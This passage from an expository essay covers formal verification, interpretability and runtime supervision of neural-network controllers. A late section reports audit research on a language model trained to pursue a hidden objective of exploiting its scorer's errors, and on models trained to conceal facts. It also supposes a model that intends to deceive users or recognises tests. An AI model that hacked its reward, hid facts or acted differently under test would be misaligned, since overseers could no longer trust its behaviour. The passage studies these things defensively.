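The program therefore branches, cutting the region at zero and calculating new bounds for each half. When x is positive, the first unit is off and the second is on, so u is exactly −x and x + u is exactly 0. The other half works the same way, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the program drops each branch as soon as its bounds prove the property there and keeps splitting the rest. It can also adjust the slope of the lower line, here 1/2, to tighten the bounds. The same few operations apply to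 every branch, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of branches in parallel.

### What verifiers can now handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Each problem has a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branching.

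The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. Four tools also solved all 100 of the competition's logic puzzles, which were encoded as networks and had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier.

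The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. It settled only 160 of 200 problems on two classifiers with fewer than 4 million weights, although the team that set those problems had removed the easiest ones. The verifier needs almost no computation for a unit that stays on or stays off throughout the region, and has to branch only on undecided units. One set of problems uses networks rewritten to have more undecided units but the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

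Verifiers are programs too, so they can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set of problems with violations deliberately hidden from the usual searches. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months.

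A wrong claim of proof can go unnoticed, whereas the organisers can easily expose a wrong claim of a violation by running the network on the supposed counterexample. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the team that set the problems had filtered out those with known counterexamples, and it warns that the set may therefore fail to reveal faulty verifiers. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

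### From one answer to a whole run

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, and say nothing about where the aircraft will be a minute later. For that, the verifier has to include the plant. Let the small network above control a plant that follows

next x = x + 0.1u

Since u is −x, each step multiplies x by 0.9. From any start in [−1, 1], the state is in [−0.9, 0.9] after one step and keeps shrinking towards zero.

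The reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. If it contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe when started from any state in that starting set. For many plants, the reachable set cannot be calculated exactly, and Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no algorithm can do so for sufficiently general plants. Tools therefore calculate an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually contains other states too.

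The proof succeeds only if the over-approximation is tight enough. With plain intervals, x and u both lie in [−1, 1], so the next x lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. The calculation allows for x = 1 and u = 1 together, which can't happen. The linear bounds put the next x between 0.9x − 0.05 and 0.9x + 0.05, which gives [−0.95, 0.95]. Repeating each calculation gives the following limits on the size of x.

| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
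|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 |
| Linear bounds | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.077 |
| Exact dependence | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

Every bound in the table is correct, but with plain intervals a good controller appears to diverge. So when a verifier fails to prove safety, either the controller is unsafe or the bounds are too loose, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

Linear bounds also show that a state starting in [−1, 1] never leaves that interval, however many steps the system takes. They show that one step takes every state in [−1, 1] to a state in [−0.95, 0.95], so the next step also starts inside [−1, 1], and so does every step after it.

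### How large a closed loop can be

The pendulum problem comes from a separate competition for closed loops. In 2026 four tools attempted its 12 problems. The networks had at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results, among others.

| Task | State variables | Hidden units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
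| Steering a simple car model to a goal | 4 | 500 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Lifting a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Docking a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | No tool settled it |

The tools settled ten of the 12 problems, either by proving the property or by finding a violation. The ten included an airplane model with 12 state variables and a simplified version of aircraft collision avoidance, for which the tools first had to assume a fixed pilot response to each instruction. For a pole balanced on a cart, one tool succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width. That controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and each of the 500 steps can loosen the bounds a little. The docking problem has a simple plant, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute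 the problem's difficulty to its specification, in which the permitted speed is a nonlinear function of distance.

Cutting the starting region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, just as branching does for a network. One tool used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor. This soon requires a lot of computation, because cutting the range of each of 12 variables into eight parts would produce about 69 billion boxes.

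The way a network is trained can make it easier to prove safe. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the organisers supplied two networks, one with ordinary training and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds for the second.

A proof also depends on easily overlooked details of the control loop, such as how often the network acts. Three tools proved that the pendulum's network meets its specification when the network acts 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that acts continuously, and under that assumption the same network breaks the specification.

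### Certificates

Following a closed loop step by step lets errors accumulate. A certificate, which avoids this, is a function of the state whose properties, once checked, prove that the loop is stable or stays safe.

Stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, V, which behaves like stored energy. If the controller is supposed to bring the state to rest at zero, V must meet three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
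- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(next x) < V(x) for every x except 0

For a plant that moves continuously, the third condition is that the rate of change of V is negative. In the example loop, V = x² works. Each step turns x into 0.9x, so V falls by 19%, to 0.81x², from any starting point. After ten steps, V is about 12% of its initial value.

Engineers can usually check the conditions only within a bounded region, and the state might leave that region even while V is falling. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) therefore guarantees stability only from starting states where V is at most δ, a value chosen so that all states with V ≤ δ lie inside the region. Since V can't rise, the state can't leave the region.

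Safety proofs use a barrier function, B. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give its conditions for continuous motion:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- ∇B(x)·ẋ + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition lets B fall while it is above zero, but not once it reaches zero, so the state never crosses into the unsafe region. In the example, suppose every state outside [−1, 1] is unsafe, and take B = 1 − x². One step changes B to 1 − 0.81x², which is never lower than before, so no run that starts in [−1, 1] leaves it.

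In both cases, checking a single step from every state is enough to cover all future time. Finding the function is difficult. Guessing x² was easy, but hardly anyone could guess a suitable function for a quadrotor.

### A learner and a verifier

Researchers often train a second network as the certificate, usually together with the controller. The learner adjusts both networks until the conditions hold on a sample of states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

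For example, suppose that the learner starts with the controller u = −25x and the candidate V = x² for the toy plant. The verifier returns x = 1, because the controller sends 1 to −1.5 and V rises from 1 to 2.25. The learner then weakens the controller. With u = −kx, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1k, so the certificate is valid for any k between 0 and 20.

Learned certificates are hard to verify close to the resting point, where V and its rate of change both approach zero and a numerical solver can't distinguish a tiny negative number from zero. Hu and colleagues therefore use the solver only outside a small ball around that point, and check the inside separately with a linear approximation of the plant. They also estimate the plant's equations from recorded data, assuming they know which kinds of terms the equations can contain, and derive stricter conditions for noisy data.

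Controllers rarely have access to the complete state, although these methods usually assume they do. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues extended learned Lyapunov functions to controllers that have to estimate the state from limited sensor readings.

Certificates now appear in the verification competition too. One set of 80 problems concerns a controller and Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. A small network replaces the equations of motion. The two leading tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, but the next best settled only nine. Another set contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of its problems. Half of those certificates were invalid, so a trained certificate deserves little trust until someone has checked it.

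### Checking a certificate while the system runs

The computation needed to check a certificate everywhere grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has 10¹² points, whereas a single path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate only where the system is about to go. At each step, their monitor calculates all the states the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its controls. If that set includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier conditions in the part of the set near the barrier's edge. If a condition fails, a backup controller can take over.

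The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step every tenth of a second. A conventional verifier proved a small barrier network, with two layers of eight units, in 50 seconds, but had produced no result after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when checking 20 seconds ahead. It also showed that the larger network was a faulty certificate, finding violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking four seconds ahead and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead.

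The results also suggest that a certificate with faults in some states can still be good enough for the states a particular run visits. The drawback is that any warning comes during operation, so the backup may not have time to act if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region.

### Repairing a controller that fails the check

Retraining a controller that fails verification can cause new failures elsewhere, so Kresse and colleagues designed ReachECO, which changes only the parts responsible for the original failure. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and take one fixed action in each. Ordinary training methods can produce such controllers, and engineers can build them as logic circuits.

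ReachECO calculates reachable sets step by step until one of them touches an unsafe state. It then tries other actions at the last step before the failure. That step may be too late, because a car can already be going too fast to stop in time. If no action works, the program goes back a step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a way to avoid the unsafe state or reaches the start. A solver then chooses one action for each affected cell so that all the repairs work together, favoring actions close to the original ones. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

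One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car, had completed 1,000 runs without a failure. Its failure rate was therefore below about 0.3% by the zero-failure bound, but the verifier still found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The sampled runs had almost never visited some of the repaired regions. The repaired controller has a proof of safety, which the original lacks, but the researchers can't say whether the changes prevented rare failures or only made up for loose bounds.

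They also tried the docking task on which the competition's tools had failed. All three of their controllers passed verification after repair, and the worst needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. This suggests that choosing a controller with verification in mind can matter as much as improving the verifier, though it doesn't settle the competition's problem, which concerns a different kind of network.

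For adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained the controllers for another 200,000 steps with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, but none became completely safe, even in simulated runs. However, all of these plants have only a few state variables, and searching many steps ahead takes a lot of computation.

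### Proving that bad behaviour lasts

Proof can also show that a controller fails. If a simulated pendulum swings for an hour without settling, it might still settle in the second hour, or the swinging might come from rounding errors. In the toy plant with k = 20, the failure is certain to last. Each step multiplies x by −1, so a state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Two steps are enough to prove this, because they return the state exactly to where it began.

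With a real network and ordinary computer arithmetic, the return is never quite exact. A computer-assisted proof usually handles this by drawing a tiny box around the suspected cycle and using interval arithmetic, which accounts for every rounding error, to show that a true cycle must exist inside the box. Similarly, when a simulated run breaks the specification in the competition, CORA recalculates the run with sets before reporting a violation.

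Besides proving with computer assistance that the pendulum can swing forever under the readable formula, Cyranka and colleagues found that a typical controller with a high average score still had many runs in which poor behaviour persisted. Simpler controllers, including very small networks and readable formulas, had more of these runs. Replacing a network with a simple rule extracted from it may therefore make such faults more common, though it also makes them easier to prove.

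### Large networks that see through cameras

No one has yet proved a useful safety property for a large network that controls a machine in the open world from camera images. One reason is the size of these networks. Another is that a proof that a car always brakes for pedestrians needs a precise definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one in terms of pixels.

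Most proofs about image networks cover small changes to a particular picture. One set of competition problems asks whether a classifier keeps its answer when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs are harder for larger changes. One classifier in the competition correctly classifies 83.5% of ordinary test pictures. When every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range, the tool α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is right and stays right for only 66% of them. With changes of up to 8/255, the figure for a similar network was 35%, although that network was also less accurate on unchanged pictures.

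One way around the missing description is to replace the camera with a generator. In another set of problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The researchers attached it to a second network that draws the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for everything else in the scene. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that the last two numbers can represent rain, low sun and fresh tyre marks.

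Some tools accept a weaker guarantee so that they can handle larger networks. NNV, for example, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Like testing, this method depends on samples that represent the conditions of use.

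## The case for understanding how the network works

A verifier can prove that a network meets its specification without anyone learning what rule the network follows. Some researchers think engineers also need to know the rule, because a specification covers only the requirements someone thought to include.

Vladimir Slepnev argued in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (2018) that an imitation of something we value may pass many tests and still be unsafe to rely on. Slepnev wanted engineers to understand the original well enough to make the imitation's behaviour "not only similar but based on the right reasons".

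Number theory has a test that a number can pass for the wrong reason. If n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n for every whole number a, so a quick test for primes is to check this for a few values of a. But 561 passes for every a, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because the numbers one less than its prime factors (2, 10 and 16) all divide 560. Trying more values of a would therefore never show that 561 isn't prime.

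In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses composite numbers that pass a primality test as a model of a worse problem. If a computer searches for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes, it may well return a composite. Similarly, a system that searches for actions with good predicted camera footage may find one that tampers with the camera.

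A long record of success is evidence only about similar tasks, and it is hard to say which similarities matter without some idea of how the controller works. For example, a CoinRun level with the coin moved looks much like any other to a person, but a controller trained with the coin always in the same place may fail to collect it.

Engineers may not need complete understanding. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that they could have formal guarantees about what a network learns without extracting all of its knowledge. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activity, also aims at partial explanations for now. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether interpretability makes AI systems safer. They see it as working alongside behavioural tests and list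 false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation among its risks.

### Reading a variable and then changing it

Researchers usually begin with a probe. They run the network many times and record its internal activity, a list of numbers g. They then train a very simple program to predict something from that list, such as whether the pendulum is about to swing left or right. For each possible answer k, the probe multiplies the numbers in g by a list of weights wₖ and adds up the results:

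scoreₖ = wₖ · g

The prediction is the answer with the highest score. If the probe does well on new runs, the activity contains the information.

The network may not use the information a probe reads, however. Suppose one unit in the pendulum's network always outputs the rod's speed, but the weight connecting that unit to the torque is zero. A probe could read the speed perfectly, but the unit would not affect the torque.

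An intervention can test whether the network uses the variable. While the network is running, the researcher replaces g with g + wₖ, which raises the score for answer k, and lets the computation continue. If the action changes as it should when k is true, the network uses the variable. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because two quantities can rise and fall together when neither affects the other. Here the researcher holds the input fixed and changes only g, so any change in the action must come from the edit. A large enough edit will disrupt almost any network, though, so a careful researcher predicts a specific new action and compares the result with the effects of random edits of the same size.

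To find a circuit, researchers trace the weights to work out which units compute the variable, where it goes next, and how the weights along the way change it. An explanation based on weights can apply to every input, whereas an intervention shows only what happened on the inputs researchers tested.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

The most thoroughly studied learned controller of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

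In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and a memory that carries over from one move to the next. The researchers did not build in a planning procedure or a model of the game, but the network played as though it planned. It solved more levels when they made it wait a few steps before moving.

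Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of this type. They guessed that the network would record, for every square, the direction in which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They tested this with probes, each of which read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and chose between up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict the directions.

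When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route sometimes changed when it turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate while the network waited.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction weights at the start of the long one. The player took the long walking route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. By comparison, random edits of similar size succeeded in about 30% of cases at most layers. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight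 orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar edits on difficult standard levels. The F1 score in the table combines missed and false detections, and 100 is perfect. In the last column, an edit to a box's direction counts as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions, because the network tended to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box.

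| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action, average | Edits that changed the action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the player's direction, but editing with it had less effect. Anyone who relied on the probes' predictions alone would have overestimated how much the network used three of these four variables.

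Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walked in a circle and returned to where it started without touching a box, although each step lowered its score. A tester would probably have recorded this as a defect. The researchers suspected that the network was using the time to work out its plan. The plan they read from the network was worse at the start of these circles than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 score of 51 against 68), and it improved faster during the circles. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the player followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

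### Tracing the circuit

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59 of them hold the plan. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. A high number on a square in a "box down" channel means that the network will push a box down from that square.

The mechanism that builds the plan has four main parts:

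- One set of weights marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the player.
- Another copies each mark to the next square in the same direction, or less strongly around a corner, so that routes grow from both ends.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the copying weights carry back along a blocked route until they erase it.
- Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

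This amounts to a search from both ends that can back out of dead ends. The 2024 paper had found no clear sign of a search, though it described that conclusion as uncertain.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 channels carried over reduced it by only 10.5%, while doing the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels that hold the next move changed the move in 99.7% of cases. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channel, with much the same weights between them.

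The work also helps explain why edits to the player's direction worked so well for Bush and colleagues but so badly on standard levels. The channels for the player's movement matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues designed their levels around a long walk.

Even this explanation leaves gaps. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know what makes the network leave one box to work on another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch to a different plan for no apparent reason. An assessor would care most about gaps like these, because unexpected failures are likely where small changes have large effects.

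### Tests that the circuit suggests

Neither grid size nor the number of boxes quite predicts where the Sokoban player fails, though a black-box tester might try increasing either one. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage, which fits only one size of grid, the network solved some levels three to four times larger than those it was trained on. Yet it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the grid reached 16 by 16.

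The circuit explains the difference: the marks weaken as the network copies them from square to square, so a long enough route fades before its two ends meet. The researchers already knew about the zigzag failures, so this was not a prediction, but it suggested a repair they could test. They multiplied the copying weights by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. On larger levels the routes faded again, and a factor of 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop on one 40-by-40 level.

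Another experiment did test a prediction. The circuit implies that the network takes whichever route connects first. That is usually the shortest route, so ordinary games could hardly show whether the network compares lengths instead, just as ordinary CoinRun levels could hardly separate competing explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one. A network that compared lengths would have taken the short route both times, so the first result is strong evidence against that rule.

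### A maze network with more than one goal

Interpretability can also be useful when a network has learned the wrong goal. Besides their CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In one case, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner during training. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

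In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict from behaviour alone whether the network would go to the cheese. Across about 5,000 mazes, predictions based on three distance measurements were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels and 32,768 numbers. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. To check them, they copied these channels' activity from one maze into another. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, 40% of the copies changed the network's most likely move at the point where the routes divide. When it was in the same place, only 11% did, so the channels carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

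Setting a single number in one channel to 5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which means the network has other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues had not found. This comparison is a good check on any explanation of this kind, because if changing the known mechanism has less effect than changing the thing it responds to, the explanation is missing part of the mechanism.

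Some results remain puzzling. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. With a similar edit for the corner, adding worked but subtracting did not. An engineer therefore could not safely assume that reversing such an edit would reverse its effect.

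### Robots that follow written instructions

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 2025, Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking and colleagues looked for units in two such models, π0 and OpenVLA, whose effects correspond to words for speed or direction. Raising the activity of these units changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a real arm, without retraining the model.

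Because these are interventions, they show that the units influence the movement, but not how the model gets from an image to the decision to move fast or slowly. That matters more for a robot near people, which should slow down because a person is close and not because of something that happened to appear with people in the training data.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something readable. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the angle above 0.1?", that ends in an action.

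A tree fitted only to the network's recorded decisions would run into compounding error, as behaviour cloning does. In VIPER, the tree controls the system while the program records the states it reaches. The program then finds the action the network would have taken in each state, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It weights each state by the difference between the expected scores of the best and worst actions, so that states count for more where a wrong action could lower the score most.

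Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for a simple version of the video game Pong and gave it to a verifier. The verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and missed the ball. Because the tree was readable, they could find the faulty branch and fix it by adding a rule. The verifier then proved that the repaired controller never loses. They also extracted a tree that provably balances a pole on a cart.

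The proof applies to the tree, so the tree itself has to control the machine. If engineers read the tree but deploy the network, they are relying on the two behaving alike. A tree that agrees with the network on 99.9% of steps still disagrees about once every 50 seconds at 20 steps per second, and the network's failures may all occur on those steps. VIPER also works best when the inputs are already meaningful, such as positions and speeds. A tree that tests single pixels would be no easier to understand than the network. Cyranka and colleagues also found, with their readable pendulum formula, that a simpler controller is not always safer.

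### Estimating failures that no test has produced

An assessor may not need a readable rule if they can estimate the probability of failure from the network's internals. Estimating it from tests normally requires seeing the controller fail. Importance sampling makes failures appear sooner, but it still needs some to occur.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that needs no example of an input that produces the rare output. Both methods estimate how often a small language model, given random text, outputs a particular word or word fragment. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model and found the true probabilities by running it about 4.3 billion times.

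The method that needs no example of the rare output records the model's final internal activity on each of n runs and splits it into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated with each other. It then pairs every a with every b, including those from different runs, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the rare output. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

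Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still consider the other approach worth pursuing, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger a failure, which may be too hard in the cases that matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine successive stages, each with a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure.

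A more radical method does not run any inputs through the network. Take a single ReLU whose input z follows the standard bell curve. The average of ReLU(z) is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

which anyone can calculate directly. Estimating it by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this idea to whole networks. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the distribution of the activity in each layer from that in the layer before. They describe each distribution by its cumulants: the averages, then the variances and covariances, then higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve.

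In one test on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It took about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, while sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy.

This is an impressive result, but these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives the weights structure, and Wu and colleagues' method has no good guarantee for such networks. Depth is also a problem, because they conjecture that the mean squared error for a network with L layers of n units is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant they track. The pendulum's network runs 20 times in one second, which is roughly equivalent to 40 layers of 25 units. L/n is then above 1, so tracking more cumulants would not improve the guarantee, even if the weights were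 random.

ARC, where both groups worked, hopes to handle trained networks by monitoring their training. Its intended system would detect each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and use that structure to correct the estimate. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it, without having seen such a failure. The plan is far from complete, and ARC concedes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. The plan also relies on sampling to learn what inputs the model will receive, which ARC justifies by arguing that nature, unlike the model's weights, was not trained to look good to us.

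### What a partial explanation can miss

Finding one mechanism in a network is much easier than showing that it has no others. If researchers can explain 99% of a controller's decisions, a failure that happens once in 10,000 decisions may lie entirely in the other 1%. To show that a controller has a low failure rate, the explanation would have to be almost complete, and the Sokoban work shows how much effort that would take even for a network with only 1.29 million weights.

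Understanding every neuron separately would not be enough, because a harmful plan might not be visible in any one of them. As ARC points out, deception would arise from how the parts interact.

Methods also tend to miss what nobody designed them to find. Bush and colleagues had to guess which two concepts to probe for. They guessed well, but Sokoban has simple rules and a grid that matches the network's layout. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for a household robot.

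There may even be limits in principle to what we can learn from a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method could extract anything from its code except the program's output for each input. If training produced weights like that, we would learn no more from studying the finished network than from testing it, which is one reason ARC wants to watch the training. ARC has also considered whether a network could reach the same output by two different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. The example of 561 is encouraging, because better tests separate it from the primes. But mathematicians needed a long time to find those tests, and ARC's post puts the chance that some useful general guarantee exists at only about 20%.

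Researchers can test what the methods miss by hiding something in a network and checking whether the methods reveal it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the program that scored its answers. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

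This is the same idea as planting faults to measure a search, and the same cautions apply. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The successful teams also had the training data, so it is unclear how much of their success came from looking inside the model. Internal methods did less well in a study by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) of language models trained to conceal particular facts. In most settings, the best technique was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

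Internal evidence may also fail to persuade the people who have to act on it. Suppose a probe indicates that a model intends to deceive its users, but the model has never done so in a test. A manager who wants to release the model can reasonably reply that the probe may be wrong. The finding becomes much more convincing if it leads the team to a situation in which the model does deceive someone, since anybody can rerun that test. But such a situation may be impossible to create safely, or the model may recognise it as a test. The developers would then have to decide whether to trust the probe, and they could defend that decision only with evidence of how often similar probes had been right.

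## The case for supervising the controller instead of trusting it

After major surgery, patients can often give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Too much morphine can kill, and nobody can verify that a patient will press the button safely, so the pump limits the dose however often the patient presses. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses this pump as an example of a machine that must be safe even though one of its components can't be verified. Engineers can treat a learned controller the same way. If a simple, verified component can always keep the machine safe, the learned controller only has to be useful, and engineers don't need to explain its weights.

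Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", also the title of his 2001 paper. The principle led to the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### How the Simplex architecture works

An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine most of the time. A trusted backup can do much less, but engineers have verified it. A monitor watches the machine and gives control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

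The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement for handwritten software. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one could handle.

This design has a large practical advantage for learned controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying the monitor and backup doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. A team could retrain its network every week without losing the evidence for the limits the monitor enforces.

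### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks its specification acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

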